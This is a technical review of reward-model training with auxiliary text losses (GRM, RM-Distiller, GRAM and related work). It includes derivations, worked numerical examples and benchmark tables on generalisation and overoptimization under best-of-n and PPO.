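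$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_c|x)$ is the probability that the language-model head gives to the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log\pi(y_c|x)$ without the sigmoid, but the sigmoid hardly matters for answers of normal length. For a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, $\log\pi(y_c|x)$ is −200 and the loss is 20.0, a tenth of the ordinary loss. Yang and colleagues chose this form so that the same $\alpha$ would suit all three text losses.

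The second is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses the rejected answer $y_r$ and a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The third omits the frozen copy, which saves memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-noref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi(y_r|x)}\right)$$

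These two are more alike than they look. Write $\Delta$ for $\log\pi(y_c|x) - \log\pi(y_r|x)$, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference in the frozen copy. The gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\nabla\Delta, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-noref}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

For a given pair, the gradient points in the same direction with or without the reference model, which changes only how much the pair counts. At the start of training, $\Delta$ equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so with a reference every pair's gradient is multiplied by 0.5. Without one, the multiplier is 0.018 if the chosen answer's log-probability is 40 higher than the rejected answer's, and 0.982 if it is 40 lower. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so training without a reference gives the most weight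 to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

DPO does not hold the network at its starting point, even though its loss uses a frozen copy of the starting network. The loss has a nonzero gradient there, and it depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability, so both answers could become a thousand times less probable without changing the loss.

RM-Distiller, the method of Zhou and colleagues, changes both parts of the total loss. It replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a regression on scores that the teacher model gives to the two answers on a scale of 1 to 10. If those scores are $s_c$ and $s_r$, the reward loss is

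$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big((r_c - r_r) - (s_c - s_r)\big)^2$$

The text is the teacher's own answer to the prompt, which goes through the backbone as a third sequence. If it has $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the text loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[-a\log P(y_t) + b\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P)\Big]$$

where $P$ and $P_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. The second compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the teacher didn't choose. The total loss is $(1-a-b)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, and both weights are 0.2 in the preferred setting. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they play different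 roles from GRM's.)

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and student probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL term is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

If the teacher's text contains the first token, the log-likelihood term is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. With a weight of 0.2 each, the two terms add 0.017 and 0.139 to the loss.

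Those numbers understate the effect of the KL term, because training follows gradients. The gradient of the log-likelihood term with respect to the student's logits for the three tokens is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the gradient of the KL term is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The KL term's value is 12% of the log-likelihood term's, but its gradient is about 40% as long.

The two terms also have different targets. The log-likelihood term is lowest when the student gives the first token a probability of 1, and the KL term is lowest when the student matches the teacher. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, which is 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The two targets would coincide over many texts sampled from the teacher's full distribution, but Zhou and colleagues sampled from the teacher, Qwen3-14B, with settings that favour likely tokens (a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of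 0.8). In this example, those settings would always select the first token, so the student would learn to be more confident than its teacher.

The KL term requires the teacher's probability for every token in a vocabulary that both models share. These probabilities aren't available from GPT-4o, the other teacher that Zhou and colleagues used, so with that teacher $b$ is zero and the student learns only from the text.

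### Why predicting text could preserve structure

Let $u_v$ be the language-model head's weight vector for token $v$. The gradient of the log-likelihood term with respect to the hidden state before token $y_{t+1}$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,[-\log P(y_{t+1})]}{\partial h_t} = \sum_v P(v)\,u_v - u_{y_{t+1}}$$

The generative loss pushes each hidden state towards the output vector of the token that came next and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss with a linear head pushes two hidden states per preference pair, both along the line of the head's weights $w$. Adding the generative loss on a chosen answer of 200 tokens adds 200 pushes in directions that depend on the tokens.

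The text loss is also affected by changes to the hidden state that don't affect the pairwise loss. Adding a vector $\delta$ to a hidden state leaves every next-token probability unchanged only if $u_v \cdot \delta$ is the same for all tokens $v$. With 150,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, normally no nonzero $\delta$ satisfies this condition. So if reward training flattened one of the 2,047 directions that don't affect the score, some predictions would change, and the text loss would rise if they got worse.

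Moving the hidden state raises the text loss much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state start at their best values for predicting text, and the reward loss pushes on each with a constant force of 0.1. Moving the first by $\delta$ adds $50\delta^2$ to the text loss, and moving the second by $\delta$ adds $0.5\delta^2$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the forces on the first coordinate balance after it has moved 0.099. The second moves 9.9, a hundred times as far. The text loss doesn't constrain a coordinate that has no effect on the prediction of the training text.

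A generative loss protects the backbone against some kinds of damage better than others. A randomly initialized reward head at first pushes hidden states in an arbitrary direction, and the generative loss counteracts this if that direction matters for text prediction. Weight decay can remove dimensions that don't help lower the reward loss, but many of them help predict text, so the generative loss helps preserve them. The generative loss doesn't stop the reward head from rewarding length when length is the easiest difference to learn, because a backbone that predicts text well still encodes length, and this loss doesn't train the reward head to ignore it.

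### Gaps in the protection

The reward is computed from the hidden state at the last token, and the text loss doesn't act on that state directly. Both methods predict each token of the answer from the hidden state at the token before it, so the language-model head makes no prediction from the last state during training. The text loss still gives that state some indirect protection, because the same backbone weights compute the hidden states at every token and attention carries information from earlier tokens to the last one.

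That connection may be weak. Many formats end every answer with the same marker, so a network can easily process the last token differently from the rest. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, which had no such text loss, reward training changed the final hidden state much more than the others.

Rejected answers are another gap in this constraint. GRM's SFT loss applies only to the chosen answer, so it sends no gradient through the hidden states along the rejected one. The DPO losses do act on the rejected answer, but they make it less probable, so they seem poorly suited to preserving the network's ability to model such text. RM-Distiller applies its text loss only to the teacher's answer, which is not one of the two answers that the reward head scores.

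This matters because a reward model has to recognise bad answers. In the cat example, the text loss encourages the backbone to predict "superposition" at the token just before the crucial word. To score the false answer correctly, the network must also detect that "entanglement" was wrong and carry that information to the last token. Training on good answers develops this ability much less.

Changes in the language-model head can also offset changes in the backbone, leaving the text loss the same. If $U$ is the head's weight matrix and $A$ is any invertible matrix, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $U$ with $UA^{-1}$ leaves all next-token probabilities unchanged. For example, the backbone could shrink one coordinate of $h$ to a tenth of its size while the head multiplied the corresponding weights by ten. No information would be lost, but the reward head would receive a much weaker signal from that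 coordinate. Freezing the language-model head would prevent this, but Yang and colleagues say they train it.

Even with a frozen head, the features that help predict text may differ from those that help judge it. In the earlier example of correctness and clarity, the reward model gave clarity too little weight on unfamiliar answers, but the language-model head used a different coordinate that hadn't changed, so the damage would not have affected a text loss. Real networks share more features between the two tasks, and a model that predicts a mathematical proof well probably encodes some information about whether each step is valid. But grammar and topic are enough to predict many tokens, and the validity of an argument may affect only a few.

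Training on text changes a network as well as preserving it. In the KL example, the student starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the KL term reaches zero only when they match the teacher's. The term therefore pulls the student towards the teacher rather than back to its own pretrained state. If the teacher is better, this may improve the student even if reward training would have done no damage.

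GRM has a milder form of the same ambiguity. Its text loss makes the network better at producing chosen answers, and Yang and colleagues count this adaptation to the preference data as an advantage. The loss also carries information about the preferences because it treats the chosen answer differently from the rejected one. Their slides describe the DPO version as using implicit reward learning for regularization. A higher accuracy could therefore come from learning the same preferences a second time through the text loss.

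Using a frozen copy of the student as its teacher would separate preservation from the other explanations. The KL term would start at zero and rise only if training changed the student's predictions. Yang and colleagues come closer to this with a variant of GRM trained on web pages, scientific papers and books than with their main version, because such text doesn't show which answers people preferred.

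### The adversarial derivation

Yang and colleagues also claim that the text loss prevents overfitting to spurious features, and they motivate it by deriving it from a contest between the reward model and a policy. They start from the objective

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma\max_\pi J(\theta,\pi)\Big\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights and $J$ is the KL-penalised reward that reinforcement learning maximises, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty and a reference model as the starting policy. The second term penalises the reward model if some policy could obtain high scores while staying near the reference. High scores on answers that the training data say nothing about would raise this penalty, so the objective directly addresses overoptimization.

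The best policy against a given reward model has a known formula:

$$\pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y')/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi^*_\theta$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by $Z_\theta(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r_\theta = \beta(\log\pi^*_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z_\theta)$.

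With this formula, the penalty becomes the average of $\beta\log Z_\theta(x)$. The scores need a fixed zero, because adding a positive constant to all of them would raise the penalty without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss. Yang and colleagues assume that the scores average zero over some fixed distribution of answers, and they use the dataset's chosen answers as that distribution. Apart from a constant, the penalty is then $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi^*_\theta(y_c|x)$, which is an SFT loss on the adversary.

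The DPO term comes instead from the reward loss, which Yang and colleagues split into shares of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. In the second share, they replace each reward with its expression in terms of $\pi^*_\theta$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z_\theta(x)$ cancels and the result has the form of a DPO loss. They then let the coefficients vary independently, so the objective has separately weighted terms for the original reward loss, a DPO loss on the adversary $\pi^*_\theta$, and an SFT loss on that adversary.

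At this stage the DPO term equals the reward loss for every $\theta$, so it adds no regularization. Only the SFT term comes from the adversary, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why it worked better in their experiments.

The derivation breaks at the next step, where Yang and colleagues "relax the relationship" between the reward and $\pi^*_\theta$ and replace $\pi^*_\theta$ with the language-model head's probabilities. Before this step, the reward model and the reference model together determined the adversary completely, so the only way to lower the SFT loss was to change the rewards. The language-model head has its own weights, and nothing in the loss requires its probabilities to agree with the rewards.

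Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model. The reward model scores the chosen answer, A, at 1 and the rejected answer, B, at 0. C never occurs in the data, but the reward model scores it at 3. With $\beta$ set to 1, the adversary gives A a probability of 0.11, and the SFT loss is 2.17. Reducing C's score to 0 would raise A's probability to 0.58 and lower the SFT loss to 0.55, without changing the Bradley-Terry loss on A and B. The original objective therefore pushes C's score down even though C is not in the preference data.

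With a separate language-model head, the network can reach the same SFT loss of 0.55 by giving A a probability of 0.58 directly. C's score stays at 3, and best-of-3 selection still returns C. Changes to the shared backbone might shift C's score, but the loss makes a fall no more likely than a rise.

Yang and colleagues replaced the adversary because calculating $Z_\theta(x)$ requires summing over every answer the reference model could write, which is impossible for real text. They expect the shared parameters to preserve some of the connection between the two heads. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the derivation. In their slides, they interpret the SFT loss as training a reward model against an adversarial policy, but that interpretation describes the objective before the replacement.

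They also tried removing the language-model head and expressing the objective in terms of rewards alone. They dropped the term containing $Z_\theta(x)$, because its sum is impossible to compute, and kept one that encourages high scores for chosen answers. This helped little or not at all, but it did not test the original idea. In the three-answer example, $Z_\theta(x)$ is the only part of the penalty that depends on C's score, so the simplified loss would not affect that score either.

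### Comparing the weights

GRM's default weight of 0.01 and RM-Distiller's 0.2 aren't directly comparable, because GRM's formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens, while RM-Distiller averages over tokens. For a long answer, GRM's weight on the summed log-likelihood loss is $\alpha\beta = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. For 200 tokens, the sum is 200 times the average, so the equivalent weight on the average is 0.2, the same as RM-Distiller's.

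The table repeats this calculation for the other settings, again with 200 tokens. The equivalent weights are calculated from the papers' published formulas and are not reported in the papers themselves. The plain-log version of GRM uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning without the sigmoid or $\beta$.

| Setting | Weight on average log-likelihood loss | Weight on reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, default head, α = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
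| GRM, linear head, α = 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| GRM, plain log, α = 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.999 |
| GRM, plain log, α = 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| RM-Distiller, GPT-4o as teacher | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| RM-Distiller, Qwen3-14B as teacher | 0.2, plus 0.2 on the KL term | 0.6 |

The default GRM and its plain-log version with $\alpha = 0.001$ use the same weight, which is consistent with their similar accuracy. The linear version uses a tenth of that weight, so the resemblance to RM-Distiller does not hold for every form of GRM.

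All of this depends on summing the log-probabilities. If a GRM implementation averaged them before applying the sigmoid, the equivalent weight would be only about 0.0005, and the text loss would have almost no influence.

GRM's equivalent weight also grows with answer length, from 0.05 at 50 tokens to 0.8 at 800, so long chosen answers dominate its text loss. RM-Distiller instead gives each teacher answer the same total weight.

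The reward losses also differ in strength. When the gap between two scores is 1, the Bradley-Terry loss, weighted by 0.99, has a gradient of magnitude 0.27 with respect to the gap. If the teacher scored the answers 4 points apart, the gradient of RM-Distiller's squared error has magnitude $0.6 \times 2 \times 3 = 3.6$, about 13 times as large. A margin of 4 is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues kept their rewritten pairs only if the teacher's scores differed by more than 3. The same weight on the text loss therefore counteracts the reward loss less early in RM-Distiller's training. Once the gap reaches 4, the squared error's gradient is zero, while the Bradley-Terry loss would continue to widen the gap.

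## Experiments with text-generation losses on preference data

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI added a text-generation loss to a scoring model in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), three years before GRM. They wanted to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from 100 attempts by a language model. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each of about 7,500 training problems, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained the scoring model, a second network called the verifier, to predict those labels. They also continued training it as a language model on the original human-written solutions, which they repeated 100 times so that the two kinds of data were equally common.

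Removing the text loss made the verifier worse, and Cobbe and colleagues call including it "a strict improvement". They reason that a verifier that better understands the language of solutions should be better at telling solutions apart. By this explanation, the text loss could help by teaching the verifier something new, even if no pretrained knowledge was at risk. The labels also recorded correctness instead of preference, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't address unfamiliar data. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, also helped, especially in verifiers that scored only the finished solution.

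Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did a more informative experiment on preference pairs. They first trained models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using votes or reverted edits to decide which text was better, and then fine-tuned them on smaller target tasks. They compared skipping the first stage with running it using only the preference loss, only a text-generation loss on the better sample, or both. The second stage used both losses in every case.

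First-stage training with the preference loss alone helped when the target task had few examples, but with more examples the model did worse than one that had skipped that stage. The text loss alone made little difference, and the two losses together transferred best. Learning from the better samples can't explain the whole benefit, because the text-only model learned from the same samples and gained almost nothing. The preference loss alone probably did some damage, since it could leave the network a worse starting point than the pretrained model. The damage may not all have been in the backbone, because a reward head trained on Reddit votes could also be a poor start for another task.

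Askell and colleagues suggest that the preference loss tends to make the model learn trivial features, such as length and token frequency, and that the text loss forces it to use more substantial ones. They didn't test this by examining the features.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. Before training the strong model as a reward model, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it to generate every answer in the comparison data, including those people had ranked worst, and ignored the rankings. They then measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered, meaning the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels. The text training raised this share by roughly 10–20%, even though the strong model trained on true labels had also received it and improved. Combined with stopping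 training at the best point, which requires true labels, the share reached 30–40%.

The text training ended before reward training began, so it couldn't counteract the reward gradients as a joint loss does. Some of the benefit of a text loss may therefore come from making the model familiar with the kind of text it will judge. Burns and colleagues also caution that people or stronger models wrote some of the answers, which could have taught the student something it didn't know.

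### GRM on unfamiliar pairs

Yang and colleagues trained GRM from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They used LoRA and made two passes over the data. The baseline was an ordinary reward model with a linear head. They also compared GRM with three other methods. A margin loss trains the model to produce a larger score gap when the dataset's ratings of the two answers are further apart, label smoothing reduces the penalty for being uncertain about a label, and an ensemble averages the scores of three reward models.

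The table gives percent accuracy for Gemma 2B. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test, and the other two are out-of-distribution. The general-text rows show the GRM variant trained on web pages, papers and books.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Baseline | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
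| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, general text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| 40,000 | Baseline | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
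| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | GRM, general text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT version gained 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on familiar data. It gained 2.2 points on MT-Bench, slightly less than the ensemble. HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the published tables have no error bars. All three text losses gave similar gains with this much data, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance, although all three are measured against the same baseline.

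GRM's default head is also larger than the linear head of the baseline in this table. The larger head is probably not responsible for the gain, because Yang and colleagues found that GRM was less accurate on unfamiliar pairs with the text loss at a weight of zero than at the default weight of 0.01.

Accuracy was also worse at a weight of 0.1, and the useful range can be narrow. In the plain-log form with 40,000 pairs, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.005 cut accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, erasing most of the gain over the baseline. Yang and colleagues say they chose the number of epochs using held-out training data, but they show the effect of the weight on the test sets. If they also used the test sets to choose the weight, the reported gains are somewhat overstated.

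### GRM on RewardBench

On the first RewardBench, the advantage over simpler methods depends heavily on the base model and the amount of data. These are average accuracies over its four categories:

| Method | Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Mistral 7B, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Margin loss | 70.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
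| Ensemble | 71.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.3 |
| GRM, SFT, default head | 70.8 | 66.8 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| GRM, SFT, linear head | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, default head | 70.2 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, linear head | 70.2 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |

GRM did best with Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs. The version with the same linear head as the baseline raised accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3%, and all four versions scored within a percentage point of each other. Label smoothing, the best of the alternatives, reached 72.1%.

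With Gemma 2B and 400,000 pairs, the methods had similar overall scores. Label smoothing and the ensemble scored 70.6% and 71.0%, against 70.8% and 71.5% for the two SFT versions of GRM. Label smoothing scored much higher in the reasoning category, with 77.4% against 65.2% and 69.3%. The default GRM did no better there than the baseline, at 65.3%. But label smoothing was inconsistent, and with 40,000 pairs it fell below the baseline.

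GRM with a linear head and a reference-free DPO loss also scored below the baseline. After training on 40,000 pairs, Gemma 2B scored 61.7%, 2.8 points lower than the baseline. Its reasoning accuracy was 51.2%, close to guessing, compared with 64.8% for the baseline. Replacing the DPO loss with the SFT loss raised reasoning accuracy to 77.0%, so the form of the text loss can matter as much as having one.

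The reasoning category also accounts for much of GRM's best result. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, reasoning accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%, which contributes about 6 of the 10 points gained on average. Label smoothing reached 79.7% there without any text loss. The margin loss reached 43.6%, worse than guessing, so that model must have relied on some feature that tends to accompany wrong answers. A method could therefore gain many points in this category just by stopping the reward head from relying on such a feature.

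Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B on a public dataset of about 700,000 pairs. Their model scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model built from the same base model and data. It did better on reasoning (92.3% compared with 86.4%) and slightly worse on ordinary chat (98.6% compared with 99.4%). This suggests the benefit isn't confined to small models or LoRA, but it is weaker evidence than the other comparisons because the baseline was a published model whose training settings may have differed in other ways.

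### Best-of-n, PPO and noisy labels

To study overoptimization, Yang and colleagues needed a more trusted measure of quality than the reward model under test. They used a "gold model", a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They relabelled 20,000 pairs with it, trained new reward models on those labels, and then used the gold model to judge the answers that the new models favoured.

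The best-of-$n$ experiments selected from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With reward models based on Mistral 7B, the average gold score of the selected answers rose from zero to 1.5 with GRM and to 0.5 with the baseline. GRM's gold score rose throughout, but for some of the other methods the gold score stopped rising or fell beyond about 150 answers per prompt, even though the reward model's own score kept rising.

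The differences were larger with PPO. When Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B as the policy, gold scores began falling early under the baseline methods but rose along with the reward under GRM. GPT-4o then compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With reward models based on Gemma, the GRM policy won 68 comparisons against the baseline policy and lost 27. With reward models based on Mistral, it won 73 and lost 21.

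The training settings list a KL coefficient of zero, so the policy trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. That makes overoptimization easy to observe, but GRM's advantage could be smaller with the penalty.

With label-smoothed Mistral reward models, the gold score dropped quickly under both best-of-$n$ and PPO while the reward model's score increased. Label smoothing's near-tie with GRM on RewardBench therefore doesn't show that it is as safe to optimise against, although that tie occurred with a different base model and 20 times as many pairs. The ensemble was more robust in best-of-$n$ selection, especially when it used the lowest of its three scores. But in two printed examples from PPO, the policy trained on the lowest score produced strings of repeated words.

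Yang and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs. Overoptimization became worse for most methods, but GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterwards. They acknowledge that random swaps may not resemble human errors. An annotator who consistently prefers longer answers, for example, creates a pattern that a reward model can learn, whereas random errors average out. Another limitation is that the gold model was built from Mistral 7B, like half of the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their blind spots. The GPT-4o comparison is less exposed to this problem.

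### Preservation, regularisation or extra learning

The text loss could improve accuracy on unfamiliar pairs by preserving pretrained features, by reducing overfitting as other regularisers do, or by teaching the model more about the chosen answers. Comparing GRM across data sizes helps a little. With Gemma 2B, it gained the following over the baseline:

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
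|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 40,000 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 400,000 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

Yang and colleagues say that GRM's advantage is larger when data are scarce. The gain was larger with 40,000 training pairs than with 400,000, but on the unfamiliar tests the gain with 8,000 was about the same as with 400,000. Only the gain on familiar data grew steadily as the training set shrank, as expected if the text loss were reducing overfitting. Feature distortion mainly harms performance on unfamiliar data, so it better explains the persistent gain on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 pairs, the baseline scored 65.1% on that test and a model with a frozen backbone scored 68.8%, so changing the backbone had a net harmful effect in this case.

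Comparing the text losses gives some evidence that the gain does not come from learning the preferences a second time. If it did, the DPO loss, which also uses the rejected answer, should have helped at least as much as the SFT loss. With 40,000 pairs, DPO raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 1.3 points, compared with 8.4 for SFT.

General text is a more direct test because it carries no information about preferences. With 400,000 pairs, it worked as well as the chosen answers, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench. With 40,000, it kept nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench but only half the gain on HHH-Alignment. So chosen answers seem to teach the model something useful when preference data are limited, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on them.

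This still leaves preservation and ordinary regularisation as possible explanations. General text resembles the pretraining data, so training the model to predict it should preserve pretrained features. This training also gives the shared weights a second task, which could make it harder to fit accidental patterns in the preference data whether or not those features are preserved. A fair comparison would tune the other regularisers as carefully as the text loss. Yang and colleagues tried several weights for the text loss but report label smoothing only at a strength of 0.1. They also measured accuracy and reward without probing the hidden states, so their experiments don't establish what the text loss preserved.

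### Later results with text models

*GRAM* (2025), from a separate group, tests GRM's SFT loss on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with two newer base models. It also tests freezing part of the network, another way to limit changes to the backbone.

| Base model | Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Partial freezing | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
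| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Baseline | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Partial freezing | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The 8B model improved on all three tests, by amounts similar to those in the original experiments. The 3B model got worse on all three, including a 3.7-point drop on HHH-Alignment, and *GRAM* describes the effect as "model-dependent". The 3B results are clear evidence against the claim that a text loss reliably improves generalisation.

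Partial freezing also helped the 8B model on unfamiliar data and hurt the 3B model. Perhaps the 3B model's pretrained features were less suited to judging answers and had to change more, as with the weaker image model that Kumar and colleagues tested. But size can't be the full explanation, since Gemma 2B is smaller still and benefited from the text loss. The weight of that loss may also have been poorly chosen for the 3B model, since GRM is sensitive to it.

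*GRAM*'s own method puts the text training first, as Burns and colleagues did. The model first learns to write both answers in a pair without being told which is better, then learns to name the preferred one. In models that already used label smoothing, the complete method raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.7% to 85.1% for the 8B model and from 79.0% to 83.6% for the 3B model. The 3B model could therefore benefit from text training on preference data, even though it did worse when it learned text and scoring together. However, these models express a preference through the language-model head, so the result might not apply to models with a separate reward head.

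*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also includes results for GRM, but they are hard to count as a replication. Its figures for 400,000 pairs are the same as the original figures, and its caption attributes the baseline results to earlier work. For Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, it gives 68.5% for the ordinary reward model and 76.2% for the linear SFT version of GRM, a gain of 7.7 points instead of the original 10.1. The margin, label-smoothing and ensemble averages match the original exactly, so it's unclear whether the figures that differ come from new training runs.

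### Joint training on images and text

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, a different team (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward models that judge edited images. Their backbone processes both images and text. One head scores an edit, and a language-model head learns to explain the edit's strengths and faults in writing. GPT-5 wrote 200,000 such explanations for the training data. As in GRM, the finished reward model produces a score without generating text.

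They tested whether the content of the text mattered by changing it while keeping the images, preference labels and architecture the same. EditReward-Bench and MMRB2 test visual reward models, and their scores are accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how much an image-editing model improved on two benchmarks after reinforcement learning with each reward model.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | GEdit gain | ImageEdit gain |
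|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Captions describing the images | 82.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Explanations of other examples | 68.3 | 59.2 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Explanations written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Explanations written with the score | 85.1 | 69.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Captions that only described the images gave about half the gain on both accuracy tests. Explanations helped more, even when GPT-5 hadn't seen the original dataset's score, so the benefit didn't depend on leaking that score into the text. Most of the improvement also carried over to reinforcement learning.

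Shuffling the explanations so that each one was paired with the wrong example made the reward model much worse than using no text. The shuffled text was just as fluent, so fluent text is not enough to produce the benefit. But this doesn't refute preservation, because mismatched explanations also train the model to describe things that aren't in the image, which encourages it to ignore the image. The general text in GRM's experiment didn't falsely describe any prompt or answer, which may be why it helped.

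The weights also differ greatly. Yang, Long and colleagues gave the text loss a weight of 0.7 and the ranking loss 0.3, and found that accuracy improved as the text weight increased. In GRM, a weight of 0.1 was already too high, even though its formula also divides the log-probability by ten. Preserving existing features should require only a weak constraint, so the benefit of such a large text-loss weight suggests that the backbone was learning from the explanations how to judge images.

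Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states uses. The usual calculation divides the singular values by their sum to give shares $p_i$, then takes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. On the same set of edited images, the hidden states of the model trained with explanations had an effective rank of 91.77, compared with 46.86 for the model trained only to rank.

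Yang, Long and colleagues take this as evidence that language supervision helps prevent "collapse to shallow features". It is among the more direct evidence for that claim because it concerns the hidden states themselves. But the comparison is between two trained models. Without the backbone's effective rank before reward training, we can't tell whether ranking alone removed dimensions that the text loss preserved, or GPT-5's explanations led the backbone to use dimensions it hadn't used before.

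## Experiments with distillation from a teacher model

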